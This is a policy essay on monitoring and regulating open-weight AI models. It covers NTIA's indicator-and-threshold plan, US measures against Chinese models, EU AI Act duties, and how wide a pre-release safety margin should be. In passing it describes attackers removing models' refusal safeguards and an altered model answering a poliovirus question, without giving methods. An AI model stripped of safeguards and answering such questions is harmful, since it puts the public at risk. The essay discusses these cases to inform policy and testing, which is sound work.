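NTIA's 2024 recommendations are the closest thing to an official plan for monitoring open weights. The agency found too little evidence either to restrict them at the time or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the US government keep a portfolio of risks, each with leading indicators, thresholds for those indicators and a set of possible responses. An indicator could be technical, such as an AI agent's ability to manipulate its environment, or social, such as how widely people have adopted a system. Once an indicator crossed its threshold,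 the government would consider intervening, with options ranging from rules for downstream uses to requiring hubs to keep certain weights off their platforms.

NTIA cautioned against relying on model size alone. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI referred to models with tens of billions of parameters, but Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion, beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks. NTIA also acknowledged that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively.

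President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and no agency appears to have published a portfolio with thresholds since. Parts of the idea survive at CAISI, which tests Chinese open-weight models after release and estimates how far they trail American ones. But *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the centre, since renamed CAISSI, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre published its GLM-5.3 assessment in September, so the halt can't have been complete when Congress began asking about missing reports in August. If it has now stopped publishing altogether, the public has lost one of the few sources of independent results on these models.

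The rules for testing before release are unclear. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised a voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) lists which models the framework covers as an unanswered question. MacCarthy says it apparently excludes open-weight models, both American and Chinese.

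So far, the US government has mostly focused on who uses Chinese models and has not restricted or punished their developers. An order made public in October 2026 bars DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Officials have also discussed making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to a Reuters report in Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

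Some members of Congress want to go further. In a joint report with the House select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that derivatives are much harder to trace than physical equipment and can take months to replace. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* says that the two Republican chairmen recommend banning Chinese models from government systems and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. This could reduce dependence on Chinese companies and the risk of hidden flaws, but it would not affect hackers who download the same weights.

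The EU's AI Act requires developers of openly licensed general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate their models, run adversarial tests, track and report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity protections. Tse and colleagues attribute these requirements to the EU's Code of Practice, but that code is voluntary. An open-weight developer will struggle to report incidents involving private copies, because it learns of them only if somebody tells it.

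Someone who modifies a model takes on the provider's duties if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It is reasonable to hold the maker of a dangerous version responsible, but a person who only removes refusals could argue that the model's capabilities are unchanged. A regulator may also be unable to identify the owner of a hub account.

### How much to settle before release

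Many people want to decide whether a model is safe before it is released. MacCarthy wants mandatory testing and a ban on models that fail. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes stricter conditions for more advanced models, and possibly limiting some weights to verified users, as with restricted medical databases. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also argues for a tiered approach.

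Testing is still useful even though attackers can strip out a model's safeguards, because testers can remove the refusals themselves and judge what the model can do without them, as OpenAI and Thinking Machines did. This answers the common objection that testing is pointless better than MacCarthy's reply that people can remove safeguards from closed models too. MacCarthy also cites an altered Chinese model that answered a question about making poliovirus, but he doesn't say whether the answer was correct, which matters for any claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

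The size of the safety margin is harder to settle. If a model counts as dangerous at score T, and later methods could multiply its score by g, a developer should publish it only if today's score is below T/g. Z.AI claims to have more than doubled its exploitation results in about two months, which suggests that g should be at least 2 for a well-funded developer. If the threshold were 30%, to take a made-up figure, the model would have to score below 15%. The rule fails when a model scores zero, because any multiple of zero is zero. For example, GLM-5.2's zero on Anthropic's internal benchmark was no help in predicting what its successor could do. Evaluators therefore need easier tasks, or credit for partial progress, to see how close a model is to its first success.

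A wide margin also denies defenders and researchers access to useful models. NTIA favored watching and responding because it thought banning releases in 2024 would limit the evidence needed to judge the risks. But it also said that restrictions work best before a capability appears in an open-weight model. Even its approach therefore requires a decision before release, based on what closed models can already do.

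Others think openness itself makes people safer. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access on its own moves the security problem to places that are harder to see and govern. It compares weights to encryption software, which spreads as files, rather than to centrifuges, which governments can track. It proposes controlling computing hardware instead, with safeguards for civil liberties, and making commercial distributors of open-weight models share liability for foreseeable harm. Thinking Machines says researchers learned how shallow refusal training is only because they could study open weights directly.

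That research is a benefit, and defenders can find flaws in a private copy just as attackers can. Openness can also improve detection, but only if people test the weights, and few testers return to old models.

The best policy may differ by type of harm. For hacking, closed models give some months of warning, defenders can use the same tools as attackers, and a patch protects everyone who installs it. Monitoring models after release and responding to problems could therefore work if companies patch quickly enough. Biology has no equivalent of a software update that reaches everyone within weeks, and few people test open-weight models for dangerous biological skills. A wide safety margin before release is much easier to justify for biology.
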